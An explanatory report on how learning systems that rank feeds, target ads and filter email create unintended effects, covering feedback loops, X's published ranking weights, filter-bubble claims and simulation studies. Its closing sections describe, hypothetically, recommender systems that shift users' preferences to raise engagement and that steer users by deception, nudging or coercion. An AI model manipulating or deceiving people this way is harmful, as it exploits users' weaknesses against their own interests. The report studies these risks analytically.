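# Unintended effects of learning systems that recommend news, target advertisements and filter email

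## How learning systems came to sort news, advertisements and email

Most large online services use software to decide what each person sees. A social network picks a few dozen posts for a user's screen from the thousands it could show. An advertising platform picks the advertisement that appears between them, and a mail provider sends some messages to the inbox and others to the spam folder. The software that makes these decisions is a *learning agent*, which chooses actions (what to show, send or block) and adjusts its choices based on the results. No editor makes each decision, and usually nobody writes the rules for making them. A *recommender system* is a learning agent that selects and orders items for each user.

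In the late 1990s, engineers began to build systems that learn to recommend news, target advertisements and filter email, and by the 2010s these systems ran at global scale. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have since blamed them for several side effects: a narrower range of news, hostility between political camps, job and housing advertisements that reach some groups much more than others, and wanted email that never arrives. Good evidence supports some of these claims, but little supports others. Judging them requires a basic understanding of how the systems work, and the services work in more similar ways than their users might expect.

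### One cycle in three forms

Whatever the service, the system goes round the same four steps.

1. It predicts a response. For each item it could show, a statistical model estimates how likely this particular person is to click, reply, buy or complain.
2. It chooses. On the basis of those estimates it puts some items in front of the person and holds back the rest.
3. It records what the person does next, which includes what they scroll past.
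4. It retrains. The new records join the old ones, the model's estimates shift a little, and the cycle starts again.

The last step leads back into the first, forming a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's choices shape the behaviour from which it then learns. Suppose a news app shows a new user mostly football. Most of her clicks will be on football because there is little else to click on, and the model will be retrained on those clicks as further evidence that she likes football. She may like it, but the app has no record of how she would have responded to the opera reviews it never showed her. Engineers call this *one-sided feedback*, meaning that the system learns outcomes only for the items it shows.

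*Engagement ranking* orders the items in a feed by the predicted chance that the user will click, reply, share or keep watching. It is usually compared with a *chronological feed*, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. The *amplification* of a post or political party is the extra exposure it gets under a learned ranking compared with a stated baseline, such as the chronological feed.

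Advertising adds money to the same cycle. An advertiser sets a bid and chooses a broad audience. Each time a page loads, the platform holds an auction among the advertisements that could fill the space. It multiplies each bid, roughly, by the predicted chance that this person will respond, and shows the advertisement with the highest result. An advertiser can therefore bid the same amount for everybody and still reach far more men than women, because the predictions differ or because rivals bid more to reach women. Such a difference in who sees an advertisement is called *delivery skew* when the advertiser did not ask for it.

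A spam filter makes the simplest choice of the three. The model estimates the probability that a message is unwanted, and the provider sets a threshold. If a message scores above it, the provider sends the message to the spam folder or refuses it outright. Users can correct the filter by marking a message as spam or moving one out of the spam folder, but they have to look in the folder to find mistakes, and they cannot recover messages the provider refused. One-sided feedback is probably a worse problem for spam filters than for the other two systems.

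### Three shortcuts and a debt

All three kinds of system learn from what people do. *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a book chapter by the computer scientist Nello Cristianini that appeared in print in 2021, examines why the field avoids asking people what they want, which seems the more obvious method. Cristianini argues that the systems' unexpected effects follow from the same decisions that made the systems cheap enough to build, so engineers cannot patch them one at a time as if they were separate flaws. He calls those decisions shortcuts and describes three.

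Early AI researchers wanted to discover the principles behind a skill and then program them. To build a translator, for example, they would first work out how language functions. Decades of this produced little that anyone could use. From the late 1990s, more and more researchers settled for statistical correlations instead of models. A translation system could consist mostly of memorised phrase pairs, and a bookshop's software could recommend a novel without any account of why a reader would like it.

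Statistical learning needs a great deal of data, and making good data is expensive. The second shortcut was therefore to use data "from the wild", such as old translations, web pages or purchase records, which already existed as by-products of other activities. Nobody had collected or checked this data for use in statistical learning.

Engineers still had to tell the system which of its choices were good. Users could say so, but most find it a chore. The third shortcut was to use *implicit feedback*, which is behaviour such as clicks, replies or watch time, instead of asking users what they want. A click here is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of the one they want, such as relevance or satisfaction.

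Cristianini finds an early statement of this assumption in a 1996 workshop paper on search engines by Justin Boyan, Dayne Freitag and Thorsten Joachims. Instead of asking users which search results were good, they recorded which ones people followed. They reasoned that each user sees a detailed abstract of every result before choosing, so "the hits clicked by each user are highly likely to be relevant". This argument is sensible for search, where the user types in what she is looking for, reads a summary, and clicks on what seems to match. It is weaker for a feed, where she has typed nothing and the system has picked the options. But the technique spread easily from search to recommendation. Researchers proposed implicit feedback for recommender systems in 1998, and around the same time Amazon was already telling customers what other buyers of a book had also bought.

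In between, according to Cristianini, the aim changed without anyone quite deciding to change it. Software built to find what users asked for began to suggest what they might be persuaded to take, and advertisers became the paying customers. People click on things they want, but also on things they cannot resist and would not endorse on reflection, and the recorded click is the same in both cases. Cristianini writes that, at least from the agent's side, "revealing preferences is not different than revealing weaknesses". If the clicks come from weakness, then engineers have built a machine that specialises in finding and exploiting the weaknesses of individual users.

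Cristianini says these shortcuts build up *ethical debt*. The phrase adapts "technical debt", which the programmer Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for the rework that a team takes on when it ships software quickly and untidily. Ethical debt is the future work needed to deal with harms to users and others. Economists would call these harms externalities, because they fall on people who had no control over creating them. Reducing the debt might mean letting some systems learn only from what users deliberately tell them, for instance where regulators suspect behavioural addiction. He admits that this would make the services more expensive and probably worse. He also grants that there would be no AI industry without the shortcuts, and that users often do not know what they want even when asked.

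The chapter is an experienced practitioner's argument and contains no measurements, so it can show how harm might arise but not how much there is. For feeds, the argument depends almost entirely on one of its three shortcuts, the use of implicit feedback. A recommender with a perfect causal model of its users would still exploit their weaknesses if its makers scored it on clicks, and would presumably be better at it. Later experiments examined how far what users click on differs from what they want.

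X, formerly Twitter, uses these terms differently. In its published code, it calls likes and replies "explicit" signals and keeps "implicit" for things like profile visits. Under the definition above, all of these are implicit. An angry reply, for example, is addressed to the author and is not a request to see more of the same, although the ranking system may well treat it as one.

### A ranking formula, worked through

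Twitter provides the best example of how a platform uses a proxy to rank a feed, because it published its formula. On 31 March 2023 the company released much of its recommendation code, and separately the weights that the code used. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before.

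The process runs as follows. A light model cuts a large pool of candidate posts down to a smaller one. A neural network, the "heavy ranker", then takes several thousand facts about the reader, the author and the post, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes, and estimates the probability of each kind of response. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

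score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a reply × probability of a reply) + …

and so on for the other actions. Posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. The full list in Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives a like 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 13.5. A reply that the author then responds to gets 75.

This example uses invented probabilities and, for simplicity, counts only likes and replies. A reader has a 10% chance of liking a calm post and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. For a provocative post, both chances are 3%.

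- Calm post: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005 = 0.05 + 0.0675, or about 0.12.
- Provoking post: 0.5 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.015 + 0.405 = 0.42.

The provoking post scores more than three times as high as the calm one, although the reader is over three times as likely to like the calm one. Valuing replies is reasonable for a conversation site, but the formula does not distinguish a thank-you from an insult, so it can favor provocation even if nobody at Twitter prefers it.

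The formula also lowers a post's score for predicted negative feedback. In 2023, the weight was −74 for feedback such as pressing "not interested" and −369 for reporting a post. In the example, the gap between the posts is about 0.30, so the order reverses if the model puts the chance of negative feedback just 0.41 percentage points higher for the provoking post. Narayanan thought the heavy negative weight was a good feature because it lets users teach the system what they do not want. But it only helps if readers press the button, and some would rather stay and argue.

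These weights multiply the predicted chances that one reader will like or report a post, but Landian News described them as if they applied each time somebody did so. When X published new weights in August 2026, people calculated, wrongly, that one report cancelled 468 likes, and the company added a note to the code the next day to correct them. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, recounts that the average predicted chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so the weight has to be huge to have any effect. Doubling a post's score also does not necessarily double its audience. How a score affects reach depends on the feedback loop between the system and its users, and Narayanan argued that only the company could measure that.

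### What X has published since

The weights have changed several times. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, an early analysis by a research centre at New York University, found that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. Twitter said that those first weights dated from before Elon Musk's takeover and replaced them with the ones used above.

In January 2026 X published a new version of the system, built around a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots) adapted from the Grok-1 language model. Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The structure was now public, but how the system weighed content remained unclear, according to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. On 13 August 2026 X released the weights, the filtering code, and the code that trains and runs the ranking model.

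| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 (Landian News) | Weight in August 2026 (Antipov) |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Share by copied link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the 2026 weights, the calm post scores 0.075 and the provoking one 0.165. The provoking post's score is now 2.2 times the calm post's, down from 3.6 times. The two ratios are only roughly comparable, because a different model now produces the probabilities.

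Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", and that the company had known that people who replied angrily were shown more of it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that X had also given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data in the statement. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code, describes a smaller boost, with a bonus of 15 added to the usual 5 for original posts by people who follow each other.

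If the blogger is right, the calm post now scores 0.15 when it comes from a friend. The provoking post drops to about 0.12 when it comes from a stranger, because the system multiplies the scores of unfollowed accounts by 0.75. The calm post therefore ranks higher, as Bier would hope. But a provoking post from a friend scores 0.615, so the change favours friends over strangers without specifically favouring calm posts.

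In 2023 Narayanan complained that nobody could run the system and see what it recommended, because the trained models and the data were missing. The 2026 release partly addresses this. X's product chief Keith Coleman said in an interview, excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, that people can run the ranker outside the company. X supplies artificial data for them to use. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict rule-breaking, saying that spammers would study them.

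Published code also dates quickly. Narayanan was pleased in 2023 that Twitter seemed not to predict "dwell", the time a reader lingers on a post, since people linger over things they would never choose to share. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) lists dwell among 13 behaviours predicted in a later version of the same repository. The published code may also differ from the code that runs. Musk said in July 2026 that he would invite outside reviewers to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Without such a check, readers have only the company's word that the two match. Partly for this reason, researchers rely on *audits*, in which they test a deployed system from outside by feeding it controlled inputs and recording its outputs.

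### What "unintended" means

This report calls an effect unintended if it was not part of the goal the designers gave the system and the user or advertiser did not ask for it. Twitter's stated goal was relevance. The company reported in *Ranking Tweets with TensorFlow* (2019), a post on the blog of the machine-learning library TensorFlow, that users were more satisfied, had more conversations and were more likely to come back when the best tweets came first. That description does not mention anger, but a system built to produce conversations could also produce quarrels.

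Calling an effect "unintended" does not imply anything about blame. A company can foresee an effect it does not intend, or discover one and leave it alone because fixing it would cost money. Bier's statement describes a side effect that X knew about before it acted. Whether a known side effect is still "unintended" after a year or two of inaction depends partly on how the word is defined, but when the company learned of the effect matters a good deal for its responsibility, and internal documents are the best evidence of that.

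### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and four separate claims

The most famous side effect got its name from *The Filter Bubble*, a 2011 book by the American political activist Eli Pariser. Pariser had noticed that his conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed. The software was removing them because he clicked more on links from his liberal friends. People who buy a newspaper know which one they bought, but Pariser argued that personalisation was putting each person in a private universe of information that they had not chosen to enter and could not see from the inside.

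A *filter bubble* is narrowed exposure caused by a system's personalised selection. An *echo chamber* is narrowed exposure or reinforced belief caused by people's own choice of sources and contacts. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, but the remedies are different. Changing the ranking might broaden what people in a filter bubble see, but it would do little for someone who follows only people he agrees with.

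Pariser worried about what people see, and later critics also worried about what people feel. The usual measure of this is *affective polarisation*, which means dislike of the opposing political camp. Survey researchers often ask people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and look at how coldly they rate the other side. Affective polarisation is different from disagreement about policy, since two people can hold nearly the same views on tax and still detest each other's parties.

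Public debate often treats four claims as one: that people see a narrower range of views, that their opinions change, that they become more hostile to the other side, and that the system is the cause. Any of the first three can be true without the others. People may see less from the other side without changing their opinions, or see more from it and like it less. The X example suggests the second possibility, since the posts most likely to draw an angry reply often come from opponents. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study which concluded that X's feed treats outrage as interest. If that is right, the feed is closer to the opposite of a filter bubble.

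Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Records of what appeared on people's screens can show that exposure is narrow, but to learn whether anyone changed their mind, a researcher has to ask people, preferably more than once. The claim about cause is the hardest to establish. People who read only their own side's news may have done so for years before they opened an account, and a system that learns from their clicks will then show them more of it, so the records look the same whether the habit or the ranking is responsible. To separate the two, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have seen, thought or felt under another arrangement, such as a chronological feed, a differently weighted ranking, or no social media at all. The answer can depend on which of these is used for comparison.

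## Models of feedback loops between a system and its users

A mathematical model can separate readers' habits from the ranking that learns from them, which is hard to do with a platform's records. The modeller specifies what users want and how the system learns, then simulates their interaction. The simplest models concern a system that only predicts what each user will click and gains nothing by changing users' preferences, but even such a system can go wrong.

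### A mistake that nothing corrects

Suppose a news app covers two topics, chess and gardening, and a reader would click on either 10% of the time. The app shows her each topic ten times. By chance, chess gets two clicks and gardening gets none, so the app estimates her click rate at 20% for chess and 0% for gardening. From then on, it always shows the topic with the higher estimate.

The app now shows only chess, and its estimate for chess soon improves. After another thousand showings and about a hundred clicks, the estimate is 102 out of 1,010, or 10.1%, which is nearly right. The two early clicks keep the chess estimate above zero, so the app never shows gardening again and the gardening estimate stays at 0%. In this simplest form of one-sided feedback, the app corrects an overestimate because it keeps showing the topic and seeing the results, but an underestimate stops it from collecting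 the data that would correct it.

Such bad luck is common, since a topic with a 10% click rate gets no clicks in ten showings about 35% of the time. The chance that one of two such topics gets no clicks while the other gets at least one is therefore 2 × 0.35 × 0.65, or about 45%. If the reader liked gardening twice as much as chess, the app would still stop showing gardening about 7% of the time. An engineer checking the app's accuracy would probably miss the problem, because its predictions are excellent for everything it shows.

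The usual remedy is random exploration. Suppose the app picks a topic at random for one showing in ten. Gardening then gets about 50 of the next thousand showings and about five clicks, which raises its estimate to 5 out of 60, or 8%. That is close enough to chess's estimate for gardening to overtake it before long. Exploration loses clicks when the neglected topic really is worse. If the reader's true click rate for gardening were 5%, the app would lose two or three clicks over those 50 showings. The loss is small with two topics, but a platform with millions of posts cannot try each of them on every reader.

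### When the reader's interest moves too

The reader in this example never changes. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) studies what happens if she does. The paper represents her interest in each item as a number, positive if she likes the item and negative if she does not. Each time the system shows her an item, she either clicks or does not, and her interest may change as a result.

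"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" defines filter bubbles and echo chambers so that each can be studied separately. A filter bubble occurs when a recommender shows a limited selection. An echo chamber occurs when repeated exposure to the same thing strengthens a user's interest or dislike. This differs slightly from the usual meaning, since it doesn't matter whether the user or the system chose the item. To isolate the echo chamber, the paper removes the recommender from the model, shows the user one item forever, and examines how the user's interest changes.

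They call her interest *degenerate* if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In weak degeneracy it makes larger and larger excursions but may return in between, while in strong degeneracy it leaves and does not come back. They prove that the following conditions are sufficient:

- Weak degeneracy occurs if there is some threshold above which interest always has a chance of rising, and below which it always has a chance of falling.
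- Strong degeneracy occurs if, in addition, no single step exceeds a fixed size, and interest that is already extreme moves further out by at least some fixed amount on average.

Jiang and colleagues describe the conditions as very mild. The first does not even require exposure to reinforce anything. If a coin toss moved a reader's interest up or down by one point each day, that interest would eventually pass any limit, as random walks do. But the second condition is a strong claim about people. It means that however much someone already loves football, another match report will on average increase her interest by an amount that never shrinks towards zero.

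A simpler version in the paper's appendix shows this dependence clearly. Each time the item appears, interest becomes (1 + k) times its current level, plus a constant b. If k is 0.1 and b is zero, an interest of 1 passes 100 on the 49th showing and keeps growing exponentially. If k is −0.1, interest settles at a fixed level however often the item appears. Whether k is positive or negative is an empirical question about people.

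The paper then reintroduces the recommender in a simulation, where it shows one user five items at a time from a pool of 100, over 5,000 rounds. A click changes her interest in an item by a small amount, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the other direction. The paper compares five systems. One picks at random, one has perfect information about her current interests and shows the top five, and one picks the items whose reinforcement is strongest. The other two are standard learning algorithms that mix favourites with less familiar items. One of these, UCB, adds a bonus to the score of anything it has rarely shown. With the paper's formula, UCB would show gardening again after four more showings of chess without a click.

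All the systems except the random one quickly narrowed to the five items that clicks reinforced most. The system with perfect information about her interests pushed them to extremes faster than either learning algorithm, so in this model better prediction makes the problem worse. The paper states that interest in every item runs away to infinity, but it draws the step sizes from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest and the rule pulls interest back towards the middle. Interest runs away only for the other half, which the systems find and keep showing.

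Exploration rescued gardening, but it only slows this process, because even an item shown at random gets reinforced. Adding a little noise to the perfect predictor sped up the drift, because the noise sometimes introduced items with stronger reinforcement than those it had been selecting. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

Adding new items to the pool works better. If the pool is fixed, or grows more slowly than the number of showings, the system must show at least one item an unlimited number of times. If the pool grows in proportion to the showings, the system can cap how often each item appears. In the simulations, slower growth halted or nearly halted the drift for the random system and UCB, but the other learning algorithm needed proportional growth. The two systems with perfect information degenerated at every rate tested. The paper recommends combining continuous random exploration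 with a pool that grows at least in proportion to the showings.

Publishing new articles all day does not necessarily give news sites this remedy, because an "item" in the model can also be a category, and the number of categories hardly grows. A thousand new match reports, for example, all belong to the same category, football.

### Users who become more alike

Jiang and colleagues modelled a single user, but real systems learn from many people at once. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) found in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* that this can cause problems even if nobody's tastes change. They simulated 100 users with fixed preferences. In each round, ten new items arrived and each user picked one item she had not had before. Users could judge most of an item's value in advance, but they also favoured items ranked higher.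 An item in tenth place needed about six times the appeal of the item in first place for a user to choose it.

A user may pick an item because she likes it or because it is ranked at the top, and the record of her choices does not distinguish the two. Statisticians call this confounding. If the system retrains on these choices as if they reflected only her taste, it learns partly from its own earlier rankings.

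The study compared four common recommendation methods with a random recommender and an ideal one that ranks items by their true value to the user. The four methods recommend whatever is popular, whatever matches a user's past topics, whatever her friends chose, or whatever fits hidden patterns in everyone's choices (matrix factorisation). The study measured how alike two users had become by dividing the number of items both had picked by the number that at least one had picked. Two people who have each read 50 articles, ten of them the same, score 10/90, or 0.11. Because people with similar tastes should overlap to some extent, the study subtracted the score that the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

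Systems trained only once made users slightly too alike, and the effect then faded. When retrained in every round, all four methods made users more alike than their tastes justified, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in value to them. The random recommender did not have this effect. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's, which suggests that people with unusual tastes bear most of the harm.

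This is almost the reverse of Pariser's private universes. The authors also paired users at random and found that the whole population had converged, most of all when the system recommended by popularity. They suggest that relying too heavily on a crude description of each user may both let majority taste crowd out the rest and create niche echo chambers. In a preliminary test, reweighting the recorded choices to correct for the confounding made users less alike and increased the value they got. The authors argue that platforms should at least log what they recommended alongside what people chose.

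In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with their own simulation software, working from the published description without the original code. They ran 400 trials of each method, where Chaney and colleagues had averaged results over ten, and got qualitatively similar results. A programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the original findings. But the replication kept the same simulated users, who must choose something in every round and cannot leave.

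Chong and Abeliuk (2020), in *Quantifying the Effects of Recommendation Systems*, used real ratings from Jester, a joke-recommendation site at the University of California, Berkeley, instead of simulated users. They started with 500 people's ratings, then recommended one joke to each of about 4,000 more people and looked up how that person had rated it. In one version, they retrained the system after every hundred recommendations. Recommending jokes by popularity, with retraining, gave the most unequal exposure of the methods they compared. This supports the idea that retraining can favour a few items, but each person received only one recommendation, so the study could not detect whether anyone's exposure narrowed. The ratings may also already have been confounded, because Jester had its own recommender.

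### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave a general theory of such loops. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. The paper instead lets the distribution of the data depend on the deployed model, and writes D(θ) for the distribution under a model with parameters θ. Its main illustration is a bank that predicts that an applicant may default, therefore charges him a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely.

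The natural response to shifting data is to retrain. Each new model minimises the average error on the data that the previous one produced:

θ(next) = the θ that minimises the average error on D(θ(current)).

A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use creates, so retraining it on that data returns the same model.

One of the paper's examples, about a biased coin, can be adapted to a news feed. Suppose readers click on 60% of sports posts and 40% of science posts when the system favours neither. The system then starts to place posts with higher predicted click rates nearer the top. Each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual click rate by 0.3 points from its original level. The first model predicts 60% for sports, and using it to rank posts raises the actual rate to 63%. The second model therefore predicts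 63%, which raises the rate to 63.9%. The prediction and the actual rate eventually settle at about 64.3%. The model would then pass a test of accuracy, although the ranking itself accounts for more than four of those percentage points.

Retraining does not always settle like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity* of the data, the most that the distribution can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters. β and γ describe the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and a larger γ means that the loss rises more steeply as the parameters move away from their best values. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at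 most εβ/γ. In the sports example, the distance shrinks to 0.3 of its previous size each time, so a few rounds are enough.

If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In another of the paper's examples, the outcome is always the opposite of what the model predicts, so retraining alternates between two answers forever. A traffic app could behave this way if its forecast of a clear road drew enough drivers to jam the road, and its next forecast, of a jam, emptied it.

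A stable model need not be the best one either. In the sports example, the squared error would be lower if the system predicted 75% and so pushed the actual rate up to 67.5%, because readers would then behave more predictably. Simple retraining does not search for that solution because it treats the latest data as fixed. Stable and optimal models provably lie close together when the loss is curved enough and the data depend only weakly on the model.

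Performative prediction relies on smoothness assumptions and needs no account of why people respond to a model. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) names this as the main difference between performative prediction and models that begin with people's goals. The assumptions are demanding, and the neural networks in modern feeds generally lack the required curvature in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the problem so that the data depend on the network's predictions rather than its parameters.

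The convergence theorem's second assumption, which matters more for feeds, is that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. This assumption fails in the model by Jiang and colleagues, because each showing changes the reader's tastes, so the same selection later reaches a reader with different tastes. The theorem therefore does not apply to people whose tastes keep growing stronger, the case that most worries critics of recommender systems.

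### Simulated news readers

Several groups have applied these ideas to political news. In *Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation*, Zhang, Zhu and Caverlee (2023) used 40,000 real articles, labelled by topic and by political stance from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). They created 500 artificial readers, 100 for each of five political types in a Pew Research Center survey, from "solid liberals" to "core conservatives" with a mild group of "bystanders" in between.

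Each reader first saw 140 randomly chosen articles, ten on each topic. The system learned from the clicks and then made 40,000 sets of five recommendations, retraining after every 200. In one version the readers' opinions were fixed, and in the other each click added a small amount (0.03) to the reader's preference for the article's stance on its topic.

Even when opinions were fixed, every group except the bystanders came to read more extreme articles than it had chosen from the random selection. When clicks also changed opinions, the articles read became even more extreme, and so did the opinions. An existing remedy, which reorders the recommendations to match the mix each reader chose at the start, slowed this drift but did not stop it.

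The result for fixed opinions is more informative. It shows that a system can change what people read without changing their opinions, as Chaney and colleagues also found. The finding about opinions is nearly built into the model, because the rule adds to a preference after a click and never subtracts from one. Readers therefore can't get bored or find an article from their own side unconvincing. The news supply is also unusual, with equal numbers of articles at each of the five stances, which puts two-fifths of the pool at the extremes.

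Under a different rule for updating opinions, a feed can influence a user without driving her to an extreme. Chandrasekaran, De Pasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization*, keep opinions between −1 and 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the opinions of the user's contacts, the position of the recommended article, and an outside influence such as television or a personal bias. For example, a user might have no contacts and an outside influence fixed at 0.2, with three times the weight of the feed. If the feed shows her only articles at 1, her opinion settles at 0.4.

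The system in such a model can still favour extreme content. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a click is ½ + ½ × (the reader's opinion) × (the article's position). The reader at 0.4 would click on an extreme article from her own side 70% of the time, but on one that matches her own view only 58% of the time. A system that predicts clicks correctly will therefore choose the extreme article. The paper cites earlier work in which this kind of confirmation bias led to polarisation when it alone drove clicks. The paper's own recommender gives some weight to moderation, and in simulations it greatly reduced polarisation while keeping engagement high.

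Both simulations are right about the readers they assume. Models like these can show that an effect is possible and which assumptions it needs, but not that it occurred on any platform. Counting simulations cannot settle the question either. Lucherini and colleagues reviewed 15 and found that each study of filter bubbles defined and measured them differently, and that simulations of echo chambers reached conflicting results.

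### Division without engagement ranking

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) simulates a small social network in which following is central, whereas readers in the news simulations above never choose whom to follow. Its 500 users are copies of a large language model, GPT-4o-mini, and each has the profile of a respondent to the American National Election Studies, including age, religion, party and hobbies. Over 10,000 steps, the users write posts about news headlines, repost each other and decide whom to follow.

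The network split by party. On average over five runs, about 92% of links between users with a party affiliation joined members of the same party (−0.84 on the paper's scale, where −1 means no cross-party links). Attention was also very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of reposts. Users who were more partisan had slightly more followers, but the correlation averaged only 0.11 and was almost zero in one run.

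The paper describes this basic platform as having no complex recommendation algorithm, but it does use a simple form of engagement ranking. Half of each ten-post timeline comes from accounts the user does not follow, and the platform favours posts with many reposts when filling that half. A variant that shows those five posts newest first provides better evidence, because partisan clustering did not fall without the ranking. In that model, then, users' own decisions about whom to follow are enough to produce an echo chamber. However, the measure covers only who follows whom, not whether the two sides dislike each other.

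Removing the ranking made attention more equal. The most popular account had 56 followers on average, down from 203. But it also strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. The authors suggest this may be because extreme posts stand out more in a neutral feed. Of the six changes they tried, promoting posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning reduced clustering the most, but about 87% of links were still within the same side.

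Users simulated by language models can write and argue, unlike the users represented by numbers in older simulations, but the assumptions about their behavior are harder to inspect. A language model prompted to act as a Republican may follow other Republicans because real Republicans do, or because it has learned a stereotype of them from its training text. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, but those could share the stereotype. Hiding users' biographies when others decided whether to follow them also made little difference, but posts can still reveal a user's political leanings.

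In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) point out that Larooij and Törnberg validated their network by reproducing known social patterns. Li, Wertz and colleagues attempted a stricter test of whether a change to the feed affects artificial users as it affects people. They showed 13,835 language-model users 20 feeds of 40 posts each. Adding two posts from reliable news outlets to every feed raised news's share of the users' likes, comments, reposts and follows from 1.1% to 7.6%, and adding four raised it to 12%. An earlier experiment with people had found an effect in the same direction and of similar size relative to the amount of news added, although it measured news watching rather than these interactions.

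Moving the two added posts to the first and third places had a far larger effect, raising their share of all activity to 40.8%, although they made up only a twentieth of the feed. This result was not checked against people, and it may reflect how a language model processes a list more than how a person scrolls through one.

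## Models in which the system gains by changing its users

In the loops described so far, a system changes its users only as a by-product of its predictions. Some AI researchers make the stronger claim that a system scored on engagement can raise its score by making people easier to predict or please. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued this in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. For a system that maximises clicks, he wrote, "the solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than simply to show people what they like to click on. He added that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes this passage and asks what evidence supports it. Five years later, the evidence still comes almost entirely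 from simulations.

### Clicks now or clicks later

Suppose a reader visits a news app twice and sees one article each time. She clicks on cooking articles 50% of the time and on angry political articles 40% of the time. But seeing an angry article makes her like them more, so her click rate for them rises to 70% on the next visit.

| First visit | Second visit | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking (0.5) | Cooking (0.5) | 1.0 |
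| Cooking (0.5) | Politics (0.4) | 0.9 |
| Politics (0.4) | Cooking (0.5) | 0.9 |
| Politics (0.4) | Politics (0.7) | 1.1 |

A system that maximises the next click shows cooking on both visits. A system that maximises clicks over both visits starts with politics, because doing so loses 0.1 clicks on the first visit and gains 0.2 on the second. Only the second system gains by giving up clicks now to shift her taste.

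Engineers set how much later rewards count with a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Starting with politics earns a higher discounted total if 0.4 + 0.7γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which is true when γ is above 0.5. A system with γ = 0 counts only the immediate reward and is called "myopic".

The long-horizon system does not need a theory of the reader's psychology. It can use *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. If readers who saw an angry article tended to click more on their next visit, the method attributes some of those later clicks to the article.

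A short-sighted system can change her taste too. If she had clicked on angry articles 51% of the time at the start, it would have shown her one just to get that first click, and the effect on her would have been the same. A feed full of extreme content is therefore weak evidence for Russell's claim. Better evidence would be a system that repeatedly gives up clicks now and recovers them later only because the user has changed. Random exploration also gives up clicks, but it recovers them by learning about the user.

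### Other ways to steer a user

Changing a user's tastes is only one way to get her to click. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, classify these ways by which part of the user's decision the software affects. They model both the software and the user as trying, approximately, to maximise expected utility, each with beliefs about what an action will lead to and a value for each possible outcome.

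- **Coercion** restricts the user's options or attaches conditions to them. For example, she cannot skip a promotional video.
- **Deception** misleads her about what she will get, as clickbait does.
- **Trading** offers something that benefits both sides, such as an article she wants in return for a click.
- **Nudging** exploits her biases and mental shortcuts without misrepresenting the options. It may or may not be good for her.
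- **Second-order effects** change the user herself over a longer period. They can alter what she values, as in behavioural addiction, or what she believes, such as her idea of what most people think.

The first four assume that the user's values and beliefs stay the same from one interaction to the next. Burr and colleagues suggest that second-order effects can arise unintentionally while the software pursues a short-term goal. A click does not show why the user clicked, so a system that learns from clicks could also move from trading to nudging without anyone at the company noticing.

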